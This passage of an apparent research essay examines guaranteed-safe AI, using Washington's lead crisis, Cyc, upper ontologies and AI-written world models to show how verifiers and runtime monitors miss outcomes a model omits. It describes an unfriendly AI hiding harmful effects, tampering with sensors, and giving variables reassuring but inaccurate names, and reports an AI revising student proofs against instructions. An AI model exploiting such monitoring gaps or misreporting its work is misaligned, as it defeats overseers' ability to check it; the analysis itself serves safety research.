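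Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. The model in the table, which omits lead, meets this requirement if the specification mentions only disinfectant and by-products, but not if the specification requires that the water harm no one. In that case, people have to notice that lead is missing, because the verifier receives the model as an input and has nothing to compare it with.

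A human-authored model would at least have helped an auditor here. Chemists worked out the role of lead(IV) oxide in Washington mostly after the lead appeared, but water engineers had long known that a change in treatment can affect corrosion. An auditor reading the model's short list of variables might well have asked why it included no metals.

### Optimization with missing attributes

Washington's water treatment dissolved lead as a side effect of a reasonable decision, not because anyone was searching for a treatment that would. An AI system that pursues a goal as far as it can may cause much greater harm through an omission. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain assumptions it always will.

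In their model, a world state s has L attributes that people care about, and each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. A utility function U(s) rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with each attribute. Once the resources are fully used, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. A robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the L attributes, and maximizes it.

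"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. Total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting value. The same happens if they choose any other pair.

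Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 0 and U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, and the robot's objective is x.

| x | y | U |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The first step helps because x was too low. After that, the loss in y outweighs each gain in x. If y cannot fall below −1, the robot has to stop at a utility of −3.1, but if y can fall much further, the loss can be enormous.

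The theorem generalizes this, assuming that for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, and any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it includes but omits at least one other, the final utility is at most u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

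The proof begins with the state that has the highest proxy value among the possible states with a utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that this state exists. From there, the robot can lower the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with a utility of at least u, so its utility is below u. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore ends up in a state with a utility below u, whatever optimization method it uses.

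Dalrymple and colleagues cite this work as evidence that good specifications are hard to write. It doesn't apply directly to a system that only has to satisfy a specification, because such a system can stop once it has done so. But most useful systems would also have a task. If the waterworks told an AI system to spend as little as possible on chemicals while satisfying the specification in the Washington table, the cost would be the proxy. The specification doesn't require orthophosphate, so the system could save money by leaving it out. The amount of lead in the pipes limits how far the water quality can fall, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an extreme loss, but a much smaller loss would still be serious.

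Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two ways to avoid the result. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the researchers admit that this is difficult to enforce when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, people can watch what happens and change the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, since the robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, and the best policy is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between interventions, people can ensure steady improvement by always putting the attributes that matter most at the moment into the proxy.

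This last result supports human oversight, but it assumes that people can see all the attributes and know how much each one matters. Washington's residents cared about lead, but for a long time few knew that lead levels had risen.

### Whether a set of models includes what nobody thought of

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have an answer that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not consider. They build ignorance into the model by requiring the AI system to be safe under every probability distribution in a set, called a credal set. davidad describes the idea as a conservative extension of Bayesian probability that borrows from interval arithmetic. Just as interval arithmetic replaces a single number with a range, a credal set replaces a single distribution with a convex region, which contains every mixture of any two distributions in it.

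Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people in a similar way, with sets of possible behaviours. They call such models nondeterministic, which here means that the possible behaviours don't need probabilities. Each behaviour can still have random consequences.

In a comment on davidad's post about the Open Agency Architecture, a reader summarizes part of the plan and expresses the most ambitious hope for credal sets. People write a model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and interpret it cautiously as a convex set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". Suppose an unfriendly AI proposes a policy with a hidden harmful effect. The commenter hopes that at least one model in the set will show this effect at the level of strawberries and plates, so that the policy fails in the worst case and the verifier rejects it. The set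 must also not be so pessimistic that no policy passes.

The commenter was explaining the idea, not defending it, and added that the argument relied heavily on the convex sets. If they can support the argument, there should be a tiny example in which only suitably mild policies pass. According to the commenter, davidad agreed that such an example should be possible and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

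There is a simple reason to doubt that the set will always contain the model it needs. Mixing models cannot add a harm that none of them includes. If P₁ and P₂ are two distributions and E is a harmful event, a mixture gives E the probability

λP₁(E) + (1 − λ)P₂(E), with λ between 0 and 1,

which is never higher than the larger of P₁(E) and P₂(E). If both are zero, so is the result. The harm has to be in one of the models before anyone mixes them.

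If a model has no variable for a quantity, that quantity cannot appear in any of the model's distributions. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as returning distributions over a fixed set of states S. Let s be a state in the disinfection model and ℓ the amount of lead in the water, which is not part of s. Suppose two cities have the same s at every moment, but ℓ is 5 parts per billion in one and 50 in the other. Any distribution over S that correctly describes one city also correctly describes the other, so either both cities satisfy a specification written in terms of s or neither does. Adding distributions to the credal set doesn't change this, because even the set of *all* distributions over S contains no information about lead. Using that set would also make almost every useful specification impossible to prove.

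Credal sets are much better at handling omitted causes than omitted outcomes. If corroding pipes use up some of the chlorine, the engineers can widen the range for the decay rate without knowing why the chlorine disappears, and the controller then keeps the chlorine within its limits. But a wider range cannot protect people from an outcome that isn't among the model's variables.

The plan in the comment partly avoids this problem because its lowest level is quantum chemistry. A complete description at that level includes lead atoms, whether or not anyone was thinking of lead. If the set of models also includes cities with old lead pipes, and the definition of "harmed" covers poisoning, some model will show the harm. But people would have to write a definition of harm that applies to unexpected arrangements of molecules. They would also have to exclude enough strange possibilities for some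 policy to pass, and an exclusion that seems reasonable could remove the lead pipes.

The engineers could instead add a variable for "some harm we have not thought of". If its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, no policy passes. If they limit it to one in a thousand, they need a reason for that number from outside the model.

### Small errors and large searches

Confidence in a proof can be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the model's error rate per step and n is the number of steps. Even a very small ε can lower this limit noticeably over many steps. With an ε of one in a million, it falls to about 0.90 after 100,000 steps, or a little over 11 years for a controller that acts once an hour. To be 99.9% confident over the same period, the engineers would need an ε of about one in a hundred million.

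Even if errors are not independent, the probability of at least one is at most nε, or 0.1, so the probability of none is still at least 0.90. But ε is hard to justify. If the engineers observe N independent steps without an error, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N. An ε of one in a million therefore takes three million steps without an error, or 342 years at one waterworks. They could instead combine one year of records from each of 342 waterworks, but if none of these had measured lead, the engineers would have counted every hour in which it dissolved as an hour without an error.

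The risk that a model omits a variable is also present in full from the start, rather than accumulating a little at each step. If there is a 5% chance that the disinfection model omits something dangerous, confidence in the guarantee should be at most 95%, even for a system that runs for one day.

The probability that a certified policy is unsafe also depends on how people find the policy. Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 policies, of which only five are safe. Using the model, a verifier certifies those five but also certifies 10 unsafe ones. The model is wrong about only 1% of the policies, but 10 of the 15 certified policies, or two thirds, are unsafe.

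The share of certified policies that are unsafe depends on how rare safe policies are. If 500 of the 1,000 policies were safe, only 10 of the 510 certified policies would be unsafe, or about 2%. Safe policies may be common for an ordinary waterworks controller and rare for a difficult task that nobody has done before.

Even 2% is too optimistic if the AI system doesn't pick at random. Suppose the 10 unsafe policies all save money by leaving out orthophosphate. A system that looks for the cheapest certified policy will always choose one of these 10, even though 500 safe ones are available. Testing the model on typical policies would not reveal this, because the search leads to the few policies for which the model is wrong. The commenter who summarized davidad's plan made a similar point, that anything that can find the policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

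The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is still valid if ε is the probability of error for the policy that the search selects. One could also define ε as the worst case over all policies, but that would be much harder to estimate than an average. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests partly because powerful AI is likely to create situations that have never occurred. The records from which engineers would estimate ε don't cover those situations either.

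### Monitoring a system while it runs

Nobody can be sure that a model is complete, so safety depends heavily on the monitor and backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The system needs a backup because switching off is not always safe, for example in a moving car. In their design for a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller set of core safety rules and a model that assumes less about the surroundings. There may be several such levels. The monitors check whether the main model's assumptions still hold, and are meant to act before a violation causes harm.

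Monitoring is a good defence against omitted causes. If groundwater leaks into a pipe, the chlorine at nearby taps falls below the prediction, and the waterworks can respond without knowing about the leak. An omitted outcome may not affect any of the measurements that the model predicts. In the disinfection model, the chloramine and the by-products could have matched their predictions every day while the lead rose, and the monitor would not have detected a problem. A search for cheap policies makes this failure more likely, because the verifier has already removed the policies that would disturb the variables in the model.

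Deliberate deception is a harder case. davidad wrote in 2022 that checking a policy against the whole formal model already rules out tampering with physical sensors, but the check rules out only the ways of tampering that the model includes. He also proposed combining many state estimators so that it would be harder to deceive them all. This protects only the quantities they estimate.

Another suggestion is to certify the system for a limited period and verify it again before it continues. With an ε of one in a million, confidence for a single week of hourly decisions is about 99.98%, but 100,000 hours contain about 595 weeks, and multiplying the weekly figures gives 90% again. Repeating the proof with the same model doesn't raise the overall confidence. The limited period is useful if people use it to look for things the model lacks and add what they find.

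Washington found the lead in its water through tests of household taps, which federal rules already required for reasons unrelated to disinfection. A monitor for an AI system could also include measurements from outside the model, such as blood tests or hospital admissions, which can reveal a harm that nobody predicted. These measurements are slow and noisy, though, and in Washington more than three years passed between the change of disinfectant and the newspaper report. A backup controller could have restored the old treatment, which would have produced more by-products, but it could not have removed the lead that people had already drunk.

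## What Cyc and upper ontologies show about hand-built models

The disinfection model missed the lead because it had no variable for it, so an obvious remedy is to write down far more of what people know. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is probably the most ambitious attempt to do this. He wanted to give a computer the common sense that people rarely state, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. His team wrote this knowledge by hand in formal logic, with named terms that people could read. Cyc is therefore a human-authored model of nearly everything, and it has existed long enough to show how much work such models take and what problems arise.

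### How Cyc represents common sense

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's language developed. The earliest version stored things with labelled slots, much like a modern knowledge graph, and could not express many ordinary sentences. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and they do not all share one mother. Logic shows the difference in the order of the quantifiers:

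There is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.

For every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother.

By the late 1980s the team had switched to CycL, a logical language that can express this distinction and also describe beliefs, wishes and other statements.

In CycL, predicates express properties and relations. For example, daughter(p, d) means that d is p's daughter. A hierarchy of concepts places horses under animals and animals under physical objects, so a rule about animals also applies to horses. Rules connect the predicates, as in "if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y". If asked whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc can combine the rules that daughters are children, that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and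 that happy people smile. It then answers yes and lists every step of the reasoning.

To find such rules, the team read random pieces of text and looked for knowledge the writer took for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse because barns don't have heads. The team would then generalize the fact as far as it remained true. "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but they could not extend this to all properties, because two objects can share an owner. Generalizing also saved them from writing roughly a hundred million statements like "no moose is a mouse" to keep the 10,000 most common types of living things apart. Instead, they wrote one rule that two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one contains the other.

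Nearly all of Cyc's rules have exceptions. For example, some parents don't love their children. Cyc therefore produces arguments instead of proofs, and often finds arguments on both sides of a question. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, a general rule suggests that he speaks Spanish at home, but a rule about Vitoria suggests that he speaks Basque. Cyc prefers the more specific rule. Lenat and Marcus admit that errors become more likely in long chains of reasoning. If each of 100 steps holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them hold only about 37% of the time. A verifier for guaranteed-safe AI couldn't accept such an argument as a proof.

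CycL also turned out to be too expressive for fast reasoning. Cyc's general theorem prover could in principle handle anything in the language, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations. Designers of a safety model may likewise have to choose between a language that lets people say what they mean and one that lets a verifier finish its proofs.

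### Microtheories

People also believe different things in different settings. Lenat and Marcus give the example of "There are Jedi", which is true within the *Star Wars* films and false in reality. A single theory that said both that there are Jedi and that there are none would be contradictory, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

Cyc avoids this by assigning each statement to a context, which its builders call a microtheory:

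| Microtheory | Statement | Is "There are Jedi" true? |
|---|---|---|
| StarWars | Luke is a Jedi | Yes |
| RealWorld | Nothing is a Jedi | No |

A user who asks Cyc for the names of some Jedi gets several in the Star Wars context and none in the real-world context. The answers don't conflict because no single context contains both. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, many of which cover particular years, places, activities or groups of believers. A context can inherit from others. For instance, the one for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for Canadian sports and for the real world.

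Microtheories help the builders handle contradictions as Cyc grows. When a new statement seems to contradict an old one, a software tool flags it, and the person entering the statement works out which microtheories each one holds in. Microtheories also make statements shorter, since a statement in a microtheory about 2023 doesn't have to begin with "In the year 2023".

The waterworks would need at least two microtheories, because "Nearly all the chlorine in the water is free chlorine" is true before the engineers start adding ammonia and false afterwards. Cyc could store both facts, but somebody would still have to decide which other statements carry over from one context to the next. For example, if P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another, somebody has to specify where a reasoner can conclude Q. Lenat and Marcus consider this one of the most important things to know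 about contexts.

Suppose the total chlorine measures 2 mg/L after the change in treatment. An old rule says that if the total is 2 mg/L, there is enough free chlorine. Applying that rule to the new measurement would count chloramine as free chlorine, as the probe did. Cyc would avoid this mistake if the rule stayed in its old context, but the rule's author would first have to notice that it depended on the treatment. Authors can't list every assumption of this kind. Lenat and Marcus point out that even a context as narrow as one car accident includes endless details, down to the position of each blade of grass, and that nobody will ever state most of them.

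### What Cyc cost and what it can do

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had so far taken a person-century and produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the labour at 2,000 person-years and the result at tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Liu's critical history, *Cyc* (2025), also gives 2,000 person-years, with 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million.

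If a person-year is 2,000 hours, the 1995 figures work out to about 12 minutes of work per item and the later ones to about 8. Almost three decades of better tools seem to have cut the time by only a third. This comparison is rough because the sources don't count the same thing. A summary quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) calls Liu's 30 million items "assertions", not rules, and a rule about all animals contains far more information than a fact about one horse. Lenat and Marcus also say that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent.

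It is much harder to find out how well Cyc works. Lenat and Marcus write that it can often produce arguments of a hundred steps within seconds. Their best example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had statistical correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases, most of which were noise, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. In one case the chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis, and also implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. This is a sensible use of a fallible model, because researchers could check such predictions in the patient database and catch a bad argument before anyone relied on it.

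Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it often reasons too slowly, and that it handles ordinary language less well than chatbots. They recommend combining Cyc with language models, using Cyc for checkable reasoning and the language models for breadth. Lenat founded the project, so his account of its strengths needs outside confirmation.

There is little evidence of how often Cyc's answers were right, and a list of its clients doesn't provide any. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another project with the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors ask in plain English for patients who suited a clinical study. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA and Goldman Sachs among the organizations that sought Cyc's help. It also quotes Ramanathan Guha, who worked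 on Cyc in its early years, as saying that techniques rooted in the project have touched most people's lives.

Liu concludes that Cyc has failed. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and run its own scientific experiments, but it never did. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. According to Liu, Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses are similar to what ordinary expert systems and database software can do.

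Most of this verdict is about Cyc's failure to become intelligent. Guaranteed-safe AI doesn't need an intelligent world model, so that failure is weak evidence against human-authored ones. The lack of public tests matters more. A safety case needs an estimate of how often its world model is wrong, and after 2,000 person-years of careful writing, outsiders still have no good estimate of Cyc's error rate.

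### Upper ontologies

Cyc's builders tried to put everything into one system. A more modest approach is to let specialists write separate models and agree only on an upper ontology, which defines the most general categories, such as object, process, quality and time. If a hospital's model and a waterworks' model both classify an infection as a process and a pipe as an object, the two models should be easier to join.

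Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is one of the most popular upper ontologies. *Basic Formal Ontology* (Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg, 2021) reports that it has only 38 classes and that more than 350 known projects build on it. *Ontology Enabled Hybrid Modeling and Simulation* (Beverley and Tolk, 2025) reports more than 700 open-source projects. BFO is the top level of the OBO Foundry, a collection of biological and medical ontologies that includes the Gene Ontology, a widely used vocabulary for what genes do. Hundreds of groups evidently find a shared top level useful, which is a success for hand-built models, though these numbers don't measure accuracy.

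BFO has several rivals. *Foundational ontologies in action* introduces a collection of papers in which the teams behind seven upper ontologies modelled the same everyday situations. BFO, DOLCE and TUpper, three of the seven, are all part of the same international standard, so the standard doesn't determine which one to use.

In one of the situations, someone replaces a leg of a wooden table and later demolishes the table, but the wood remains. The puzzle is whether the table and its wood are one thing or two. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *DOLCE*, treat them as two things in the same place, joined by a relation called constitution. They treat a statue and its material the same way, because the material existed before the statue and can outlast it. Otte and colleagues have no such relation in BFO and instead model a portion of wood that has the function of a table for a while.

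| Event | DOLCE | BFO |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | A table, and the wood that constitutes it | A portion of wood with a table function |
| Someone replaces a leg | The same table, but partly different wood constitutes it | The same portion of wood loses one part and gains another |
| Someone demolishes the table | The table ceases to exist and the wood remains | The wood remains but loses its table function |

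Both models describe the event reasonably, but the difference between them can affect a safety specification. Suppose a household robot must not cause any material object to cease to exist, and it saws the top of a table into planks. Borgo and colleagues assume that a table lasts only as long as its top does, so in the DOLCE model the table is gone and the robot has violated the specification. In the BFO model the wood that used to be the table still exists, so the robot has complied. A verifier would be correct in both cases. The BFO modeller could fix this by also forbidding the robot to destroy an object's function, but would first have to notice the problem.

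BFO and DOLCE disagree by design. Otte and colleagues want BFO to describe reality as science understands it, while Borgo and colleagues want DOLCE to describe the categories of ordinary language and thought. We can't use logic to choose between these aims. Even DOLCE's consistency proof shows only that its axioms don't contradict each other.

People also disagree when they use the same upper ontology. The collection began partly because its organizers had noticed that engineers could use the same ontology to build mutually inconsistent models of the same topic. *Foundational ontologies in action* calls this "puzzling if not discouraging", since ontologies are supposed to make models compatible. It lists five ways to read the story of the table, and most of the seven ontologies allow more than one. DOLCE, for example, also lets a modeller treat "table" as a role that an object plays for a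 time. *The interconnection between artifacts and realizables entities* describes a similar choice for clay made into a pot. A modeller can say that the clay still exists as the pot, that it stopped existing when the pot appeared, or that it still exists and constitutes a separate, new object.

Beverley and Tolk recommend upper ontologies but accept that models built under the same upper ontology can contradict each other. They argue that the shared top level at least lets people state precisely where they differ. If one group assumes that every "target" has material parts and another does not, their definitions can record the difference even though both use the same word. For simulations, they suggest collecting all viewpoints in one reference model, contradictions included, and then choosing a consistent subset to run. Like Cyc's microtheories, this approach leaves people to choose which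 statements belong together.

### Lessons for safety models

Premise 2, that people know what their variables mean, looks less secure in these projects than it did in the waterworks. The engineers produced inconsistent models even though they had an upper ontology with documentation and, usually, formal axioms written by its developers. An auditor who reads and approves the definition of "table" may therefore have a different idea of a table from the person who wrote the definition.

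Beverley and Tolk describe a practice that could help. Before building an ontology, developers write down questions it should be able to answer, such as which delivery routes remain usable after a distribution centre fails. People building a safety model could do the same with awkward cases. If they ask "Has the robot destroyed anything when it saws up a tabletop?" and the model's answer surprises them, they have found a difference in meaning that no proof would reveal. But this only works for cases somebody thinks to ask about.

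Cyc also raises a problem for premise 4, which requires an accurate model with stated uncertainty. Cyc's rules hold "by default", which means they can have exceptions, without any indication of how common the exceptions are. The world models of guaranteed-safe AI are better here because they can give a probability or a range for each uncertain quantity. But common sense would be hard to rewrite in this form. For example, nobody knows what percentage of parents love their children, and the answer would depend on what counts as love.

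Premise 5 requires the meanings to survive as the model grows. DOLCE has remained stable for twenty years, but an upper ontology can be stable because it contains so little about any particular subject. More specific concepts change. The seven teams also modelled marriage, whose legal rules change over time. This can be read as people keeping the word but giving it a new meaning, or as the meaning staying the same while some of the rules change. The waterworks faced the same question when deciding what its limit on "chlorine" meant after the switch to ammonia. Neither Cyc nor the upper ontologies offer a rule for answering it, although both give people a place to record the answer.

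Models of pipes, pumps and electrical grids should avoid most of Cyc's difficulties. Cyc had to represent whatever people might talk about, while a safety model for a waterworks can ignore horses, barns and kings. Many safety models also consist mostly of measurable quantities. Measuring milligrams of chlorine per litre doesn't require resolving the puzzle of the table and its wood, and a chemist can show that a decay rate is wrong in a way that no one can for a rule about parental love.

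The difficulties return when the specification mentions people. Whether someone has been "harmed" depends on what they own, what they agreed to, what they expected and what usually happens, and Cyc's team spent decades writing down this kind of knowledge. A model that only has to keep chlorine within limits is much easier to build than Cyc, but one that has to recognise every harm could need much of what Cyc contains.

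### What cheap labour changes

Lenat's team also had to do by hand what language models can now do in seconds. Lenat and Marcus report an early test in which GPT-3 had to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched something blue in the capital of France on a certain day in 2022. The result looked almost right at first and amazed the team, but it described a *date* touching the object, left out "you", and used several predicates incorrectly.

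GPT-3 is many generations old, so these mistakes are weak evidence about current models. They are also easy to catch. A program with a rule that only physical things can touch each other would reject the sentence, and the language model could try again. Less obviously, GPT-3 also replaced "the capital of France" with "Paris". Lenat and Marcus don't list this as a mistake, and for a question about 2022 it isn't one. But in a rule meant to apply indefinitely, "Paris" would refer to the wrong city if France moved its capital. No check on grammar or types would flag the substitution, and many human authors would make it too.

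Lenat and Marcus propose using Cyc and a language model to improve each other. The language model would translate ordinary sentences into rough CycL, and Cyc would correct the result and check whether it could already prove or disprove the statement. Cyc would also turn its own statements into English for the language model to translate back, and errors would be easy to correct because the original CycL is known. This is a clever source of training data, but it depends on Cyc's existing knowledge. A false statement about something that knowledge doesn't cover would pass the check because it wouldn't contradict anything in Cyc.

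Cheap labour would remove much of the cost that made Cyc so slow to build. It could also improve coherence, since many copies of one language model may follow the same conventions more consistently than fifty people do. But the copies may all misread a term in the same way, whereas people with different backgrounds have some chance of noticing that they disagree.

Review would then take most of the labour. If language models wrote 30 million assertions and people spent one minute checking each, the checking would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years. That is an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc, but a minute is hardly enough to decide whether a rule holds in every context where a system might use it. Without review, the model would contain 30,000 errors even if 99.9% of the assertions were correct. A narrow safety model with a few hundred variables would be far easier to check, because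 people could spend a day on each variable.

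## When AI systems write or extend the model

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI don't expect people to write large world models by hand, the way Lenat's team wrote Cyc. In davidad's Open Agency Architecture, AI services called "modellers" would do much of the writing, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar role for language models. In both proposals, people would review the result.

### Three senses of "human-authored"

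A model that an AI system writes or extends is human-authored only in a loose sense. Suppose an AI system extends the waterworks model with a variable called "residual" and two new equations. What people know about this variable depends on their role in adding it.

| Sense | What people have done | What they know about "residual" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Chosen the variable and written its equations | What they meant by it |
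| Human-reviewed | Read and approved what the AI system wrote | What they took it to mean when they approved it |
| Human-readable | Possibly nothing | Nothing yet, though they could read the code |

The argument for explicit models is strongest when the model is human-written, because people chose its variables. When a model is human-reviewed, how much people know about the variables depends on how carefully the reviewers read it. If the model is merely human-readable, someone still has to decode what a variable named "residual" stands for, although a few lines of Python are far easier to decode than the weights of a neural network.

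davidad's plan aims for human-reviewed models. A version-control system would track which people have reviewed each part, where they defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Some deferring is unavoidable in a model that ranges from quantum chemistry to everyday objects, because nobody is an expert on all of it. For many variables, though, approval by the whole group could then mean that one person has read the definition.

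### How an AI system builds a world model

AI agents can already write small world models, including the variables. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tested one such agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of coloured pixels and knows which actions it can take. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win, and later levels can introduce new objects and rules. The agent therefore has to find its own concepts, whereas a waterworks engineer starts with concepts such as "chlorine" and "pipe".

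The system, also called OPINE-World, uses the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to write a Python program. It repeats five steps:

1. It writes code that picks out the objects on the screen and gives them types and properties, such as "door" and "locked".
2. It writes rules that predict how each action changes these properties, and a condition for winning.
3. It plays, and stores what it saw before and after every action.
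4. It replays the stored actions through the program. If a prediction is wrong, it revises the code until all the predictions match.
5. It uses the program to search for a winning sequence of actions, and abandons the sequence as soon as a prediction fails.

OPINE-World also keeps notes in plain English, which can include guesses still too vague to program. It completed 20 of the 25 games. It scored 78.4% on a measure that compares the number of actions taken with the number people need, while the same language model without the system scored 1.5%.

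The part most relevant to safety models is a measure of whether the program lacks a variable, which the system's logs label "ontology error". Suppose a player tries to move right ten times, and moves six times but stays put four times. The games involve no chance, so something the program doesn't track must make the difference. OPINE-World groups such observations by object type, action and surroundings, and calculates for each group

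η = H(q) / log m.

Here m is the number of kinds of effect, q their estimated probabilities, and H the entropy, a standard measure of how mixed the outcomes are. The probabilities are estimated from the counts, with one added to each count so that no effect is treated as certain after only a few observations. η is close to 0 if the same effect nearly always follows and close to 1 if all effects are about equally common. The ontology error is the average of η over all groups, weighted by the number of observations in each.

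With only two kinds of effect, the player's probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, and η is 0.98. If the system adds a variable called "blocked_right", which is true when there is a wall to the player's right, all six moves fall into one group and all four failures into another, and the average η drops to 0.59. It is still fairly high because the groups are small. With ten times as many observations in the same proportions, it would be 0.14 with the new variable and 0.97 without it.

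When Courtis and colleagues removed this statistical layer, which also tells the agent what to explore, the system completed only 12 games. A similar measure could help engineers find omitted causes. If the same dose sometimes left far less chlorine at one tap than at other times, η would be high, which would suggest that the model lacked a variable, perhaps for a cracked pipe. But random variation in the waterworks, misidentified objects and hidden states also raise η. The lead in Washington's water would not have raised it, because the lead didn't change any variable in the disinfection model.

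### What a replay test leaves open

The system could have called its new variable "tired" instead of "blocked_right". The ontology error would have dropped just as far, and the program would still have passed the replay test, because the test only compares predicted changes with observed ones. Whether a variable's equations can settle its meaning without the name is a separate question. One gate in the game g50t is labeled "qinemeqqdw", and the planner can use that label as easily as "gate". An untrustworthy AI author could exploit this by giving a variable a reassuring but inaccurate name.

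Replay also can't distinguish between rules that agree on everything the agent has seen. The gate in g50t moves when somebody presses a plate, and stays where it is when they step off. OPINE-World first concluded that the gate moved once and then stayed there permanently, but in a later level a second press moved it back. The earlier levels had never included a second press of the relevant kind, so both rules had passed every test. The corrected notes still describe the gate as "latching", but the word now means only that the gate stays put between presses. A reviewer who had approved the word in its old sense would need to review it again.

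In another experiment, Courtis and colleagues gave the system a fixed record of 757 actions from g50t and tested the resulting programs on 100,000 transitions from random play. On average, the programs predicted 84% of the transitions exactly. A version of the system without the English notes averaged 67%, even though more of its proposed variables had passed the system's own statistical check. Each version had only five runs and the results varied a lot, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a variable can evidently sort the observations neatly without making the model much better at predicting anything else.

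WorldCoder, an earlier program-writing system, starts with symbols that people supply, so it only has to learn the rules. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent closer to OPINE-World. Like OPINE-World, it writes a Python model and checks it against past observations. It then simplifies the code. In the comparison by Courtis and colleagues, the agent completed 14 of the 25 games. Simpler code should be easier to read, but the shortest program that predicts a game may not use the concepts a person would. Similarly, Arbital predicted that the diamond maximizer would find more efficient encodings than "diamond".

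Games also differ from most safety problems in that the agent can learn from the reward that it has the wrong goal. OPINE-World inferred that filling all three cups would win one game. It filled them, received no reward and discarded that hypothesis. A waterworks has no score that shows whether the water has harmed somebody, so a wrong definition of "harmed" could remain in the specification for years.

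These programs also show how much a reviewer might have to reread. When the researchers changed the existing rule for which way doors slide, OPINE-World's repairs changed about five lines on average, compared with 314 for a version that had to put all its rules into one function. New levels with new objects and rules were harder, and OPINE-World changed about 108 lines, roughly a quarter of the program. Premise 5, that people still know what everything means as the model grows, would require somebody to read that quarter each time.

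### Translating statements into formal language

AI systems would also turn people's wishes into formal specifications. davidad's plan has separate services for this, which he calls "elicitors". Replay doesn't help here, because there are no past observations of what people meant. The closest evidence comes from autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a language a computer can check, such as Lean.

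*FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of mistranslation. An AI system can turn a true statement into a false one, turn a false statement into a true one, or change the meaning in some other way. The second kind is called silent correction. For example, suppose an engineer writes that if there is enough chlorine at the plant, there is enough at the tap. This is false because chlorine decays on the way. If the AI system swaps "plant" and "tap", the statement becomes true, and the engineer never finds out about the mistake.

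Silent correction happens in practice. In *LeanSide* (2026), an AI system translated the steps of students' proofs into Lean, and experts judged whether it had kept the students' meaning. It had changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). A common cause was a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices that could not be multiplied. Lean rejected the translation, and the AI system revised it until Lean accepted it, despite an instruction to keep the students' errors. Similarly, an AI author whose world model has to pass a unit check may change an equation until the units match, which removes the clue that somebody had misunderstood something.

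The error rate can be much higher for difficult material. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. One example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A plausible translation leaves out the condition that the set must contain at least one point. That version is false, so an attempt to prove it would fail and might expose the mistake. Other mistranslations can still be proved, and a successful proof does not reveal the mistake. *Sage* (2026) similarly notes that Lean's compiler accepts statements that have lost an important assumption or become trivial.

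Most of this research concerns theorems. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier work on faithfulness did not measure whether *definitions* were accurate, and includes them in its own benchmark. Definitions matter more for world models, because a wrong definition of "free chlorine" affects every equation and limit that uses it.

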